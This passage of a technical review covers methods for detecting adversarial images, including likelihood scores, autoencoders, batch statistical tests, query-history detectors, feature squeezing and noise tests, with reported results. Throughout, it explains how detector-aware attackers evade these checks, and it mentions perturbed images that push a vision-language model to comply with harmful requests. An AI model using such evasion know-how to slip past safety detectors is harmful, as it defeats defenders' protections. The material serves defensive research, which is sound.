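An attack should raise this score mainly in smooth areas. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 independently of its neighbours, the correlation falls to 0.08. In a patch of grass with the same correlation but a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls only to 0.82. An attacker can therefore make the attack harder to detect by concentrating the changes in textured areas. Sensor noise or heavy file compression can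 also disturb the same statistics without any attack.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Instead of choosing the regularities by hand, Song and colleagues trained a network to learn them. PixelCNN is a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

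The abnormality score is the average number of bits per value, with D the number of values in the image:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

A pixel value that is unlikely given its neighbours adds many bits to the image's negative log-likelihood. An attack changes thousands of values slightly, and the effects add up. If it adds an average of 0.1 bits per value to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the image's likelihood falls by a factor of about 2³⁰⁷.

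To turn the score into a decision, Song and colleagues ranked each new image by likelihood among the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Clean test images got almost evenly spread p-values, so ranking against training images doesn't seem to have distorted the p-values here.

The model used no information about the attacks or the classifier, a ResNet with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the method detected FGSM and BIM images especially well. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images also differed from those of clean images, but by less.

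Random noise of the same size also made images much less likely, although it barely affected the classifier's accuracy. Low likelihood therefore doesn't make an image adversarial, and a detector that relies on it will reject noisy photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Clean images also differ widely in likelihood. A plane against a clear sky is easier to predict than a frog among leaves. A threshold high enough to accept the frog image lets an attacker raise the plane image's score without being detected. Because the score is an average over the whole image, an attacker can also offset a disturbance in one part by smoothing another.

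### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. *MagNet* (2017), a defence by Meng and Chen, trains one on clean images only and rejects inputs that it rebuilds badly. The training minimises the average of ‖x − AE(x)‖², according to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), where AE(x) is the rebuilt image. The abnormality score is

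s(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

and *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, describes how the designer sets the threshold on separate validation images.

The reasoning is again the off-manifold assumption. If the autoencoder has learned only to produce images on the surface where natural images lie, it will rebuild an attacked image without the perturbation, and the perturbation will appear in the error. The method is closely related to the principal-component score. A purely linear autoencoder trained this way keeps the first K principal components, so its squared error is the energy in all the later ones:

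s(x)² = Σ_{j>K} (u_jᵀ(x − m))²

Here u_j is the jth direction. Unlike whitening, this sum doesn't magnify the directions in which clean images hardly vary.

Small perturbations are hard to detect because the autoencoder makes errors on clean images too. Suppose it typically misses each value by 0.05, and that it removes the perturbation completely and the perturbation is unrelated to the existing errors. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value then raises the typical error to 0.059. At 0.003 per value, the size of the Carlini-Wagner changes above, the error rises only to 0.0501. Differences in error between ordinary photographs would easily hide such a change.

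In MagNet, the detector is meant to catch inputs far from the surface. A second autoencoder rebuilds the accepted inputs before they reach the classifier, to try to remove any remaining perturbation. MagNet also has detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after rebuilding.

*Security Matters* notes that a low error also doesn't prove that an input is close to the clean data, because training doesn't stop an autoencoder from rebuilding some unnatural images well. The type of perturbation also matters. MagNet did well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attacks that minimise L2 distance, but *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it was less effective against an attack that minimises L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), even though the attacker didn't know about MagNet.

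Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried a version that uses the classifier. They fed its logits into the part of the network that reconstructs the image, so a wrong classification could spoil the reconstruction. The detection AUC on MNIST was 96.2%.

### FeatureLens: 51 hand-built features

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, returned to measurements chosen by hand. Their detector reduces each image to 51 numbers:

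- nine describe its frequencies, such as the share of energy in fine detail
- 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, including a 36-part histogram of the directions of change
- two measure the density of edges and the strength of texture
- one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images.

One of several small conventional classifiers then produces the score. The largest has about 30,000 parameters. All the classifiers train on examples of attacks, so FeatureLens is a supervised detector.

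Yang and colleagues tested it on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. When the training and test attacks were the same, the version based on decision trees (XGBoost) had an accuracy of 99.5% to 99.85%. When they differed, its average accuracy was about 95%. The lowest accuracy for any version was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet.

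That last detector still had an AUC of 99.19%, so its features separated clean from attacked images well. With equal numbers of each, an AUC that high guarantees that some threshold would have given an accuracy of at least 93.6%. At least half of the errors therefore came from applying a threshold learned on one attack to the other.

The paper also offers a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable in these features, but the proof uses a different boundary for each pair of images, which is possible for any two distinct points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images.

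These attacks did not target the detector. The near-perfect figures for Carlini-Wagner, normally the subtlest of the four, should also be checked in the way that exposed the black borders. If the clean images had been resized or compressed differently from the attacked ones, frequency features would pick up the difference and give equally high accuracy. The paper also says that DAmageNet was used only for testing, but reports results for detectors trained on it.

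Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255 and 98.2% with no limit, which fits the idea that larger perturbations leave more of a trace.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A trace too faint to see in one image may show up in the average of many. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared a batch of submitted inputs with a set of clean ones and asked whether both could come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel k(a, b) that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With clean inputs x, x′ and submitted inputs y, y′,

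MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.50 between clean inputs, 0.48 between submitted ones and 0.45 across the two groups, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.08. To set the threshold, the detector repeatedly pools the two groups, splits them at random and recomputes MMD². It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones.

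Grosse and colleagues repeated each test 200 times and looked for the smallest batch that raised an alarm every time. On MNIST, the test needed 50 inputs for FGSM, 100 for JSMA (which changed about 20 pixels per image) and 10 for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. An attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel per image, went undetected even with 500 inputs. Batches of 10 to 50 were enough for data on Android malware and cancer blood tests.

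The test can't identify which inputs are adversarial, because it measures a difference between averages. With a batch of one and a Gaussian kernel, every term in the formula except the last is constant, so the score depends only on how similar the input is to the clean set. This is kernel density estimation again, applied to the raw input. Grosse and colleagues tried a batch of one and other simple outlier tests, and found that many of them didn't work with so many dimensions. So they added a second defence for single inputs, a classifier with an extra class for adversarial ones.

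An alarm doesn't prove that an attack has taken place, because non-adversarial changes can also raise the score. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the training digits was 0.105 for unaltered test digits, 0.281 for FGSM images at a budget of 0.07, and 0.306 for digits that were only mirrored.

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. The two distributions do differ, because the classifier is wrong about every successful adversarial input and about few clean ones. But this difference is defined by the classifier's mistakes, and a detector that could recognise those mistakes would already have solved the problem. It doesn't follow that comparing pixels would reveal the difference.

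Carlini and Wagner found that it often doesn't. The same test failed against their attack with 100 MNIST images and with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial inputs.

### USAD: a better statistic for small batches

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) made such a modification. They applied the test to penultimate-layer outputs instead of pixels, so it is no longer an input-only method, and replaced MMD with two other statistics.

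The first statistic is (V_clean − V_submitted)², where V is the spread of a group. With a Gaussian kernel, V is one minus the average similarity between the group members' penultimate-layer outputs. For the second statistic, the detector adds random noise to each input several times, records how the penultimate-layer output varies, and applies an MMD test to these patterns of variation. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for their correlation, and sets the threshold by reshuffling.

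Zhou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255. With ten adversarial inputs, USAD raised an alarm in every trial, while a recent MMD test on the same kind of outputs did so in 29.2% of trials. The researchers then changed the attack to also reduce the test statistic in use. The table gives the share of attacked batches that each test flagged.

| Statistic | Attack | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
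|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | detector-unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread only | detector-aware | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise response only | detector-unaware | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Noise response only | detector-aware | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | detector-unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | detector-aware | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Spread was the better signal until the attacker targeted it. The noise response was harder to suppress, and a combination of the two was much harder to evade than either alone. Larger batches improved detection in every case, because even a small remaining difference becomes clear with enough inputs.

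The attacker can also dilute the batch with clean inputs. Under the ordinary PGD attack, USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 when 20 of the inputs were adversarial, but only 35% when ten were. It flagged 3.8% of clean batches, close to the 5% target. Spread alone flagged 77.8% of the batches with ten adversarial inputs, so the combination resists evasion better but misses more diluted batches.

Tests of this kind work poorly when attacks are rare. Suppose the 1,000,000 inputs in the earlier example, 100 of them attacks, are divided into 20,000 batches of 50. At a 5% false positive rate per batch, about 1,000 clean batches raise an alarm. If the attacks arrive at random, nearly all the affected batches contain just one, which the test can hardly distinguish from none. It would flag perhaps five of these batches, and somebody would still have to find the adversarial input in each. Batch tests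 are better suited to detecting a sudden wave of attacks.

### Comparing a user's successive queries

A black-box attacker who has no substitute classifier must try many slightly different versions of one picture on the real system, up to tens of thousands if the system returns only labels. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, review detectors that look for this search by storing earlier queries.

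The first such detector compressed each query with a small network and measured its distance from earlier queries by the same account. An attacker could avoid it by spreading the queries over several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with earlier queries from all users. It divides the image into small windows, computes a short code, called a hash, for each window, and flags the query if many of its hashes match those of an earlier query. Another detector flags accounts that submit many images for which the classifier's two highest probabilities are nearly equal, because these attacks search along the boundary between classes.

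A similarity test may flag harmless queries, such as the thousands of almost identical frames that a security camera sends. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second step, which checks whether the classifier's probabilities are correlated over time. They expect such a correlation during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, but not in ordinary video. Their expectation about video is doubtful, because the probability of "car" may well rise steadily from frame to frame as a car drives towards the camera.

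In experiments on mixed sequences of clean and attack queries, the two-step detector found all the attacks, with a false positive rate of 6%. A leading earlier system found 97% of them, with a false positive rate of 42%.

Attackers can also exploit the way a detector compares queries. Comparing hashes is faster than comparing the images properly, but nearly identical images can have different hashes. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by sending such images as queries. Their detector adds secret randomness to the hashing, so the attacker can't predict which changes to a query will evade it. It also withstood an existing attack in which the attacker adds random changes to queries and learns from the rejections.

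Query history doesn't help against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, or a substitute similar enough for attacks to transfer, because the attacker can do all the trial and error in private and submit only the finished image.

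## Scores from the output and its changes under perturbation

The abnormality scores that need the least computation use only the logits, which the classifier has already computed. Other scores need more because they slightly change the input or the network and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

### Confidence and energy

Two common scores come straight from the logits zᵢ and the softmax probabilities pᵢ:

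softmax score = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

energy = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The softmax score is high when the classifier is unsure. Energy is high when all the logits are low, which may mean that the input resembles none of the classes. Subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy by 5 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

The table applies both scores to made-up logits for the classes truck, car and frog.

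| Input | Logits | Predicted class | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 4, 2, 1 | truck | 0.16 | −4.17 |
| Unfamiliar object | −1, −3, −4 | truck | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Attacked truck, just past the boundary | 2.9, 1.5, 3 | frog | 0.53 | −3.76 |
| Attacked truck, well past the boundary | 1, 2, 9 | frog | 0.001 | −9.00 |

Energy flags the unfamiliar object, which the softmax score misses, and the softmax score flags the attack that stopped at the boundary. On both scores, the last image appears more normal than the clean truck. Energy is at most the negative of the largest logit, so an attacker who raises the frog logit to 9 guarantees an energy of −9 or lower, whatever the other logits are.

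Real attacks produce such answers. *Feature Squeezing* reports that an ImageNet classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 75.5% on clean images and 99.7% on images attacked with BIM. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 92.2% for clean images, 95.3% for BIM and about 40% to 43% for JSMA. A confidence threshold could therefore catch many JSMA images but few BIM ones. The researchers had tuned the attacks towards high confidence, as a real attacker could, because a system could easily reject low-confidence images.

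### Why a wrong answer might be fragile

An attack tunes thousands of small pixel changes to one image and one network. If that tuning is delicate, any further change to the image should partly undo it and move the network's output back towards the true class. The same change should barely affect the output for a clean image, which doesn't depend on such tuning. The scores below all rely on this assumed difference in stability.

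Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, offer some evidence for it. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and found that the distance from an attacked image to its original was, on average, 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. A random step away from the attacked image is therefore more likely to lead towards the original's class than towards any other. When they mapped the classifier's output around attacked images, the wrong class occupied a narrow cone surrounded by the original class.

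### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing removes detail from the image, for example by storing fewer colours. To reduce each value to i bits, the detector multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so if an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, it is rounded back to 0. A change from 0 to 1 survives, but if it is isolated, it can be removed by median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A third method, non-local means, averages each small patch with similar patches elsewhere in the picture.

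The score is the L1 distance between the class probabilities before and after the simplification. Suppose smoothing changes the probabilities for two images as follows.

| Image | Truck | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, as submitted | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Attacked, smoothed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clean, as submitted | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Clean, smoothed | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The attacked image scores 0.77 + 0.08 + 0.85 = 1.70, and the clean one scores 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.20. The detector's CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 separates them. The L1 distance is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so at this threshold the detector rejects an image only if at least 57% of the probability moves.

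A detector with several filters uses the largest of their distances, on the assumption that different filters work better for detecting different attacks. The table gives the share of successful attacks caught by each filter alone and by the filters in combination, with all thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Fewer colours | Median smoothing | Non-local means | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
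| MNIST | 90.3% | 86.8% | not used | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet | 60.6% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 85.9% |

On MNIST the two filters complement each other. On CIFAR-10, the other two filters add less than one percentage point to median smoothing. Combining filters can also lower the detection rate, because the largest distance on a clean image comes from whichever filter damaged it most, and the threshold has to rise to allow for that. For one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combination caught 91.5%, while the best single filter caught 95.7%.

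The detector did worst on FGSM and BIM. Its designers suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the filters can remove. That may explain the FGSM result, but it doesn't fit the BIM result very well. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 55% of successful BIM attacks, which changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.37. It caught 98% for one L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though the average change was larger, at 0.45.

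### Random noise and the logits

Random noise can also reveal that an adversarial input is fragile, often without changing the predicted label. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but typically not enough to make it the top prediction again. They therefore measured the shift in the logits.

Let a be the predicted class and b another class. For an input x and random noise η, the change in b's position relative to a is

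g_b(x, η) = [z_b(x + η) − z_a(x + η)] − [z_b(x) − z_a(x)]

The detector averages g_b over many noisy copies, subtracts the mean μ_ab of the same quantity on clean training images of class a, and divides by its standard deviation σ_ab. This step is necessary because some pairs of classes shift more than others even on clean images. If ḡ_b(x) is the result and τ_ab the threshold for that pair of classes, the detector rejects x when

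max_{b ≠ a} [ḡ_b(x) − τ_ab] ≥ 0

Suppose an attacked image of a truck has logits of 3 for "truck" and 8 for "frog", and adding noise moves their averages to 5 and 6. The classifier still predicts "frog", but the truck logit now trails by 1 instead of 5, a change of 4. If this change averages 0.5 for clean frog images, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised value is 3.5. The class with the largest excess is also a guess at the true label, so the method can correct a prediction as well as reject it.

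The main tests used PGD with 20 steps, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean images rejected | Attacked images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |

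These false positive rates are far lower than those of most detectors, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack, yet they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks on a held-out set of clean and attacked images. With ten classes, they had 90 thresholds to choose, one for each ordered pair of classes. On the seven-layer network, the detector still caught 96.1% of attacks by an L2 version of PGD while rejecting 1.0% of clean images. It caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks while rejecting 4.8% of clean images.

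Correcting the predictions raised the WideResNet's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. An adversarially trained version of the same network reached 55.2% under attack and 87.3% on clean images. The correction used an additional small classifier for each predicted class, trained on PGD images. The attacker in this comparison did not know about the detector.

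### Rebuilding the image to match the answer

MagNet's autoencoder learns to reproduce the pixels of clean images. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that this is the wrong goal for a detector. An autoencoder that reproduces its input faithfully may reproduce the perturbation as well. They instead train the autoencoder so that the classifier gives the same probabilities for the rebuilt image as for the original. If p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and AE(x) the rebuilt image, both the training loss and the abnormality score are

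s(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log[ pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(AE(x)) ]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that ADA also uses. Training changes the autoencoder but not the classifier, and both training and calibration need only clean images.

The loss does not measure how closely a rebuilt image resembles the original, and some rebuilt images look like noise to a person. Vacanti and Van Looveren consider this an advantage because a perturbation tuned to the region around one image should not work in a distant part of the input space. If the probabilities in the feature squeezing example came from rebuilt images instead of smoothed ones, the divergence score would be about 2.0 for the attacked image and 0.03 for the clean one. Unlike the L1 distance, the divergence has no upper limit. It becomes very large when the classifier gives a class high probability for the submitted image and almost none for the rebuilt one.

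When the detector flags an image, the system outputs the classifier's label for the rebuilt version. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the defence restored it to 99.3%, the same as on clean digits. An autoencoder trained on pixel error restored it to 98.9%, so the new loss made little difference. The gap was larger for FGSM at a budget of 0.3, with 98.2% accuracy for the new loss and 96.1% for pixel error. These figures are accuracies after correction, not detection rates, and handwritten digits are an easy case.

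### Switching off parts of the network

Feinman and colleagues leave the image alone and perturb the network. Dropout normally operates only during training, but they keep it on when the classifier is in use, run the image through T = 50 randomly thinned versions of the network and measure how much the answers disagree. With pᵢ the probability vector from run i and p̄ the average of all 50, the uncertainty score is

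U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ · pᵢ − p̄ · p̄

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. U is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If half the runs give "frog" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and the other half give both 0.5, then U = 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. If all runs agree, U is zero, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the score above that of the original image in 92.9% of cases, and FGSM did so in 74.7%. Attacked images also usually scored higher than originals with random noise of the same size added (88.2% of the time for Carlini-Wagner), so the score responds to more than noise.

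### Counting the steps of a fresh attack

A more direct test of fragility is to attack the submitted image again and count the steps until its label changes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, treat a low count as suspicious. They argue that training moves clean images away from the decision boundary, while most attackers stop soon after crossing it. If K is the number of steps, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on clean images, the abnormality score is

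s(x) = (μ − K) / σ

If the counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.28 gives a false positive rate of 10%. If they don't, the method first transforms them to be closer to a bell curve. Counting steps is much faster than properly estimating the distance to the boundary. CLEVER, an established estimate of that distance, took around 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. The researchers count steps rather than seconds because running time varies with the hardware.

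With BIM as the measuring attack, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.8% for Carlini-Wagner images, 95.5% for JSMA, 86.4% for BIM and 71.2% for FGSM. Local intrinsic dimensionality did better only on FGSM, with 78.9%. Zhao and colleagues blame the FGSM result on the classifier, which classified only 80.3% of clean images correctly. Many clean images lay so close to a boundary that they were as easy to attack as the adversarial ones. With a different network and different attack settings, the AUC rose to 89.9% for FGSM but fell to 91.8% for Carlini-Wagner.

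The evidence conflicts on whether attacked images lie closer to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average CLEVER estimate was 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 for FGSM images and 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner images. But Roth and colleagues measured an average distance to the nearest boundary of 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for images attacked with PGD. The difference between the attacks probably explains most of the disagreement, since Carlini-Wagner tends to stop near the boundary and PGD continues past it. The PGD result does not contradict the noise test, because an image can be sensitive to noise without being close to a boundary.

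### Extra work per input

| Score | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | none beyond a short calculation |
| Feature squeezing | two extra classifier passes on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Autoencoder divergence | one autoencoder pass and one classifier pass |
| Dropout uncertainty | 50 passes |
| Noise and logits | 256 passes for each kind and strength of noise |
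| Attack cost, measured with BIM | on clean images, an average of 65 queries on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet |

Detectors that run the network many times can avoid some of that computation. In Feinman's CIFAR-10 network, dropout affects only the last few layers, so a system could compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest. Roth and colleagues used three kinds of noise at several strengths and took a majority vote, but they report that using only the best kind and strength, with fewer noisy copies, was about ten times faster and not much worse.

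Each step of the BIM measurement also needs a gradient, so it takes more computation than an ordinary pass. Attacked images needed fewer queries than clean ones, 14 on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, so most of the detector's running time goes to clean images. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and treating any input that reaches the limit as clean. With the loose thresholds used in this test, the detector caught 93.0% of attacks on CIFAR-10 while rejecting up to 26% of clean images, and 95.2% on ImageNet while rejecting about 10%.

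### Inputs deep inside the wrong class

All these measures of fragility miss an attacked input that is as stable as a clean one. Suppose noise or smoothing reduces the frog logit's lead over the truck logit by 4. If the lead was 3, the label changes back to "truck". If the lead was 10, it drops to 6, and the probability of "frog" falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The L1 distance is then about 0.005, well within the normal range for a clean photograph.

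The logit test is harder to pass in this way, because it would still register the shift of 4. The attacker has to find an image whose logits hardly move under noise, and a high probability alone doesn't ensure that. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) note in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that an attack aiming for 100% confidence makes the answer more sensitive to noise. Their own attack instead aims for the clean image's probabilities with those of the true and target classes swapped, so that the wrong answer gets the confidence the right one had.

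In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the change in probabilities under noise separated attacked from clean images perfectly when the attack targeted only the classifier. When the attack's objective also included the average change under noise, the results were different. After about 100 steps, the probabilities for attacked images changed no more under noise than those for clean images, and with further steps they changed less.

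An attack can reach this region without any knowledge of the detector by continuing after the label has changed. In Feinman's CIFAR-10 experiment, the version of BIM that stopped at the boundary raised the dropout uncertainty of 83.4% of images, while the version that continued raised it for only 4.0%. A detector based on high uncertainty would therefore have given nearly all the images from the second version a lower abnormality score than their originals.

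Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that averages its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection on the WideResNet fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images rejected. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later work used a custom attack objective to find further flaws in the test.

### Tests that pull in opposite directions

One reply is that a stable wrong answer requires a larger perturbation, which may exceed the attacker's limit. *Feature Squeezing* tested an attack on MNIST that also tried to keep the L1 score below the threshold. With no limit on the perturbation, it succeeded on 68% of digits, but many of the results looked obviously altered. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded on 1%. Evading detection is easier with photographs. Yu and colleagues attacked feature squeezing on ImageNet with a limit of 0.1, and the detector caught at most 0.3% of the adversarial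 images at a 20% false positive rate.

The defender can also randomize the simplification. When *Feature Squeezing* chose the cutoff between black and white at random, the success rate of the unlimited attack fell from 68% to 17%. An attack prepared against three different cutoffs at once raised the rate to 46.5%. Randomness stops an attacker from exploiting one exact filter, but an input far enough inside the wrong class is stable under all the filters.

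Another approach adds a test that such an input fails. Zhao and colleagues combined their step count with a detector for large distortions and with adversarial training. An attacker who moves an input far from the boundary to pass the step count then risks rejection for changing the image too much. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the success rate of an attack designed against it from 72% to 0%, though that figure doesn't isolate the step count's contribution.

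Yu and colleagues looked for two tests that an attacked image could not easily pass together. Theoretical work suggests that in high-dimensional spaces, almost every natural image lies close to the boundary of every other class. Random noise rarely pushes an image across these boundaries, but a gradient attack does so in a few steps. A clean image should therefore be stable under noise but easy to attack. An attacked image just past the boundary fails the noise test, while one deep inside the wrong class passes it but fails the second test because it takes many steps to move out again.

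Their detector measures the change under noise, the steps a fresh attack needs to reach a randomly chosen class, and the steps it needs to reach any other class. It rejects the input if any of these is too high. *Attack as Defense* instead treats a low step count as suspicious. The low-count rule addresses attacks that stop early, while the high-count rule addresses those that push the input far into the wrong class. A detector could in principle reject both very low and very high counts.

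The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for an attack, based on PGD's loss, that tried to fool the classifier and pass all three tests. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which is enough to distort many images visibly. The false positive rate is 20% in each column.

| Attack's step size | Noise | Steps to a chosen class | Steps to any class | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
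| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

The attack passed the test with a chosen class less often as it got better at passing the noise test. The combination's detection rate never fell below 49.0%. For each step size, one of the single tests did better than the combination, because the three tests have to share the 20% of clean images that the detector may reject. The test with any class used part of that allowance and caught almost nothing here, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it matters against untargeted attacks.

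A detection rate of 49% is much better than the near-zero rate for feature squeezing, but about half the attacks still get through, and the system rejects one clean photograph in five. At a false positive rate of 10%, the worst-case detection rate was 26.4%. When attackers didn't know about the detector and kept to a limit of 0.03, it caught about 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

The method also depends on clean images being robust to noise and close to decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the one for ImageNet, and the smaller images lie relatively farther from the boundaries. The worst-case detection rate there was 37.4% at a 20% false positive rate, and Yu and colleagues recommend the detector only where both properties hold. The detector is also slow. It takes about five seconds per clean image, or about 58 days for a million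 images on one machine, mostly because the attack must run for many steps to establish that the count is too high.

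## Training with and without examples of attacks

Clean images are enough to compute nearly all the scores described so far. Designers often use attacked images anyway, because the easiest way to choose weights, settings and a threshold is to try the options on known attacks. Whether a detector is supervised or unsupervised therefore depends on how its designer built the whole system, not only on the score.

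### Where attacked images enter

Attacked images can influence four parts of a detector:

- the score, for example when a network learns to tell clean inputs from attacked ones
- the weights that combine several scores
- the hyperparameters, which are settings the designer picks before fitting anything, such as which layers to use or how many neighbours to compare
- the threshold.

A strictly unsupervised detector relies on clean inputs for all four. Several well-known detectors do not meet this standard.

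| Detector | Based on clean images | Fitted or chosen with attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | both scores, the bandwidth | the weights of the two scores |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | distances to neighbours | one weight per layer |
| Mahalanobis sum | class means, covariance | one weight per layer, the size of the pixel shift |
| Noise and logits | normal shift for each pair of classes | one threshold per pair of classes |
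| Feature squeezing | the threshold | the choice of filters |

Feinman and colleagues computed their density and uncertainty scores without attacked images, then combined them by logistic regression on clean, noisy and attacked ones:

s(x) = w₀ − w₁ log K(x) + w₂ U(x)

Only three numbers depend on the attack, but they matter. On CIFAR-10, BIM raised the uncertainty U for most images when it stopped at the decision boundary, but for very few when it continued past it. A regression trained on the version that stopped early would probably learn to treat high uncertainty as suspicious, while one trained on the version that continued would probably learn to treat low uncertainty as suspicious. Either could misjudge the version it had not been trained on.

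Detectors are sometimes called unsupervised even though their designers used attacks to choose their settings. Aldahdooh and colleagues classified feature squeezing as unsupervised, although its designers chose the combination of filters that detected attacks best. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) fitted a detector for CIFAR-100 to clean images and called the results unsupervised, but they adapted its parameters to each attack.

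Choosing between a few filters gives a designer much less room to specialise in one attack than training a network with thousands of weights. The results can still be too optimistic if the designer measures them on the same attacks used to choose the filter. A fairer test uses one set of attacks to make every design choice and a different set to measure the reported results.

### Networks trained on attacks

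The most direct supervised design trains a network D to estimate the probability that an input is adversarial. For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, training minimises

−log(1 − D(x)) − log D(x′)

If D gives the clean image a probability of 0.1 and the attacked one 0.7, the loss is 0.11 + 0.36 = 0.47. The abnormality score is D's output.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen et al.) attaches the detector D to an intermediate layer of the classifier, where the effect of the perturbation is easier to measure than in the pixels, but D then works only with that classifier.

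Gong and colleagues, also in 2017, kept D separate from the classifier and gave D the image as input. Like other input-only detectors, D works in front of any classifier but has to detect the attack from the pixels alone.

Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial inputs instead of using a separate network. A ten-class network gets an eleventh logit, and the abnormality score is the softmax probability of the new class. Suppose an input gets 0.45 for "frog", 0.40 for "adversarial" and 0.15 for the remaining classes together. A system that returns the most probable class would output "frog", whereas a threshold of 0.3 on the adversarial class would reject the input. Retraining also changes the classifier's predictions on clean images, which the other two designs leave unchanged.

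All three were among the ten schemes that Carlini and Wagner later defeated with detector-aware attacks.

### Learning from the class scores

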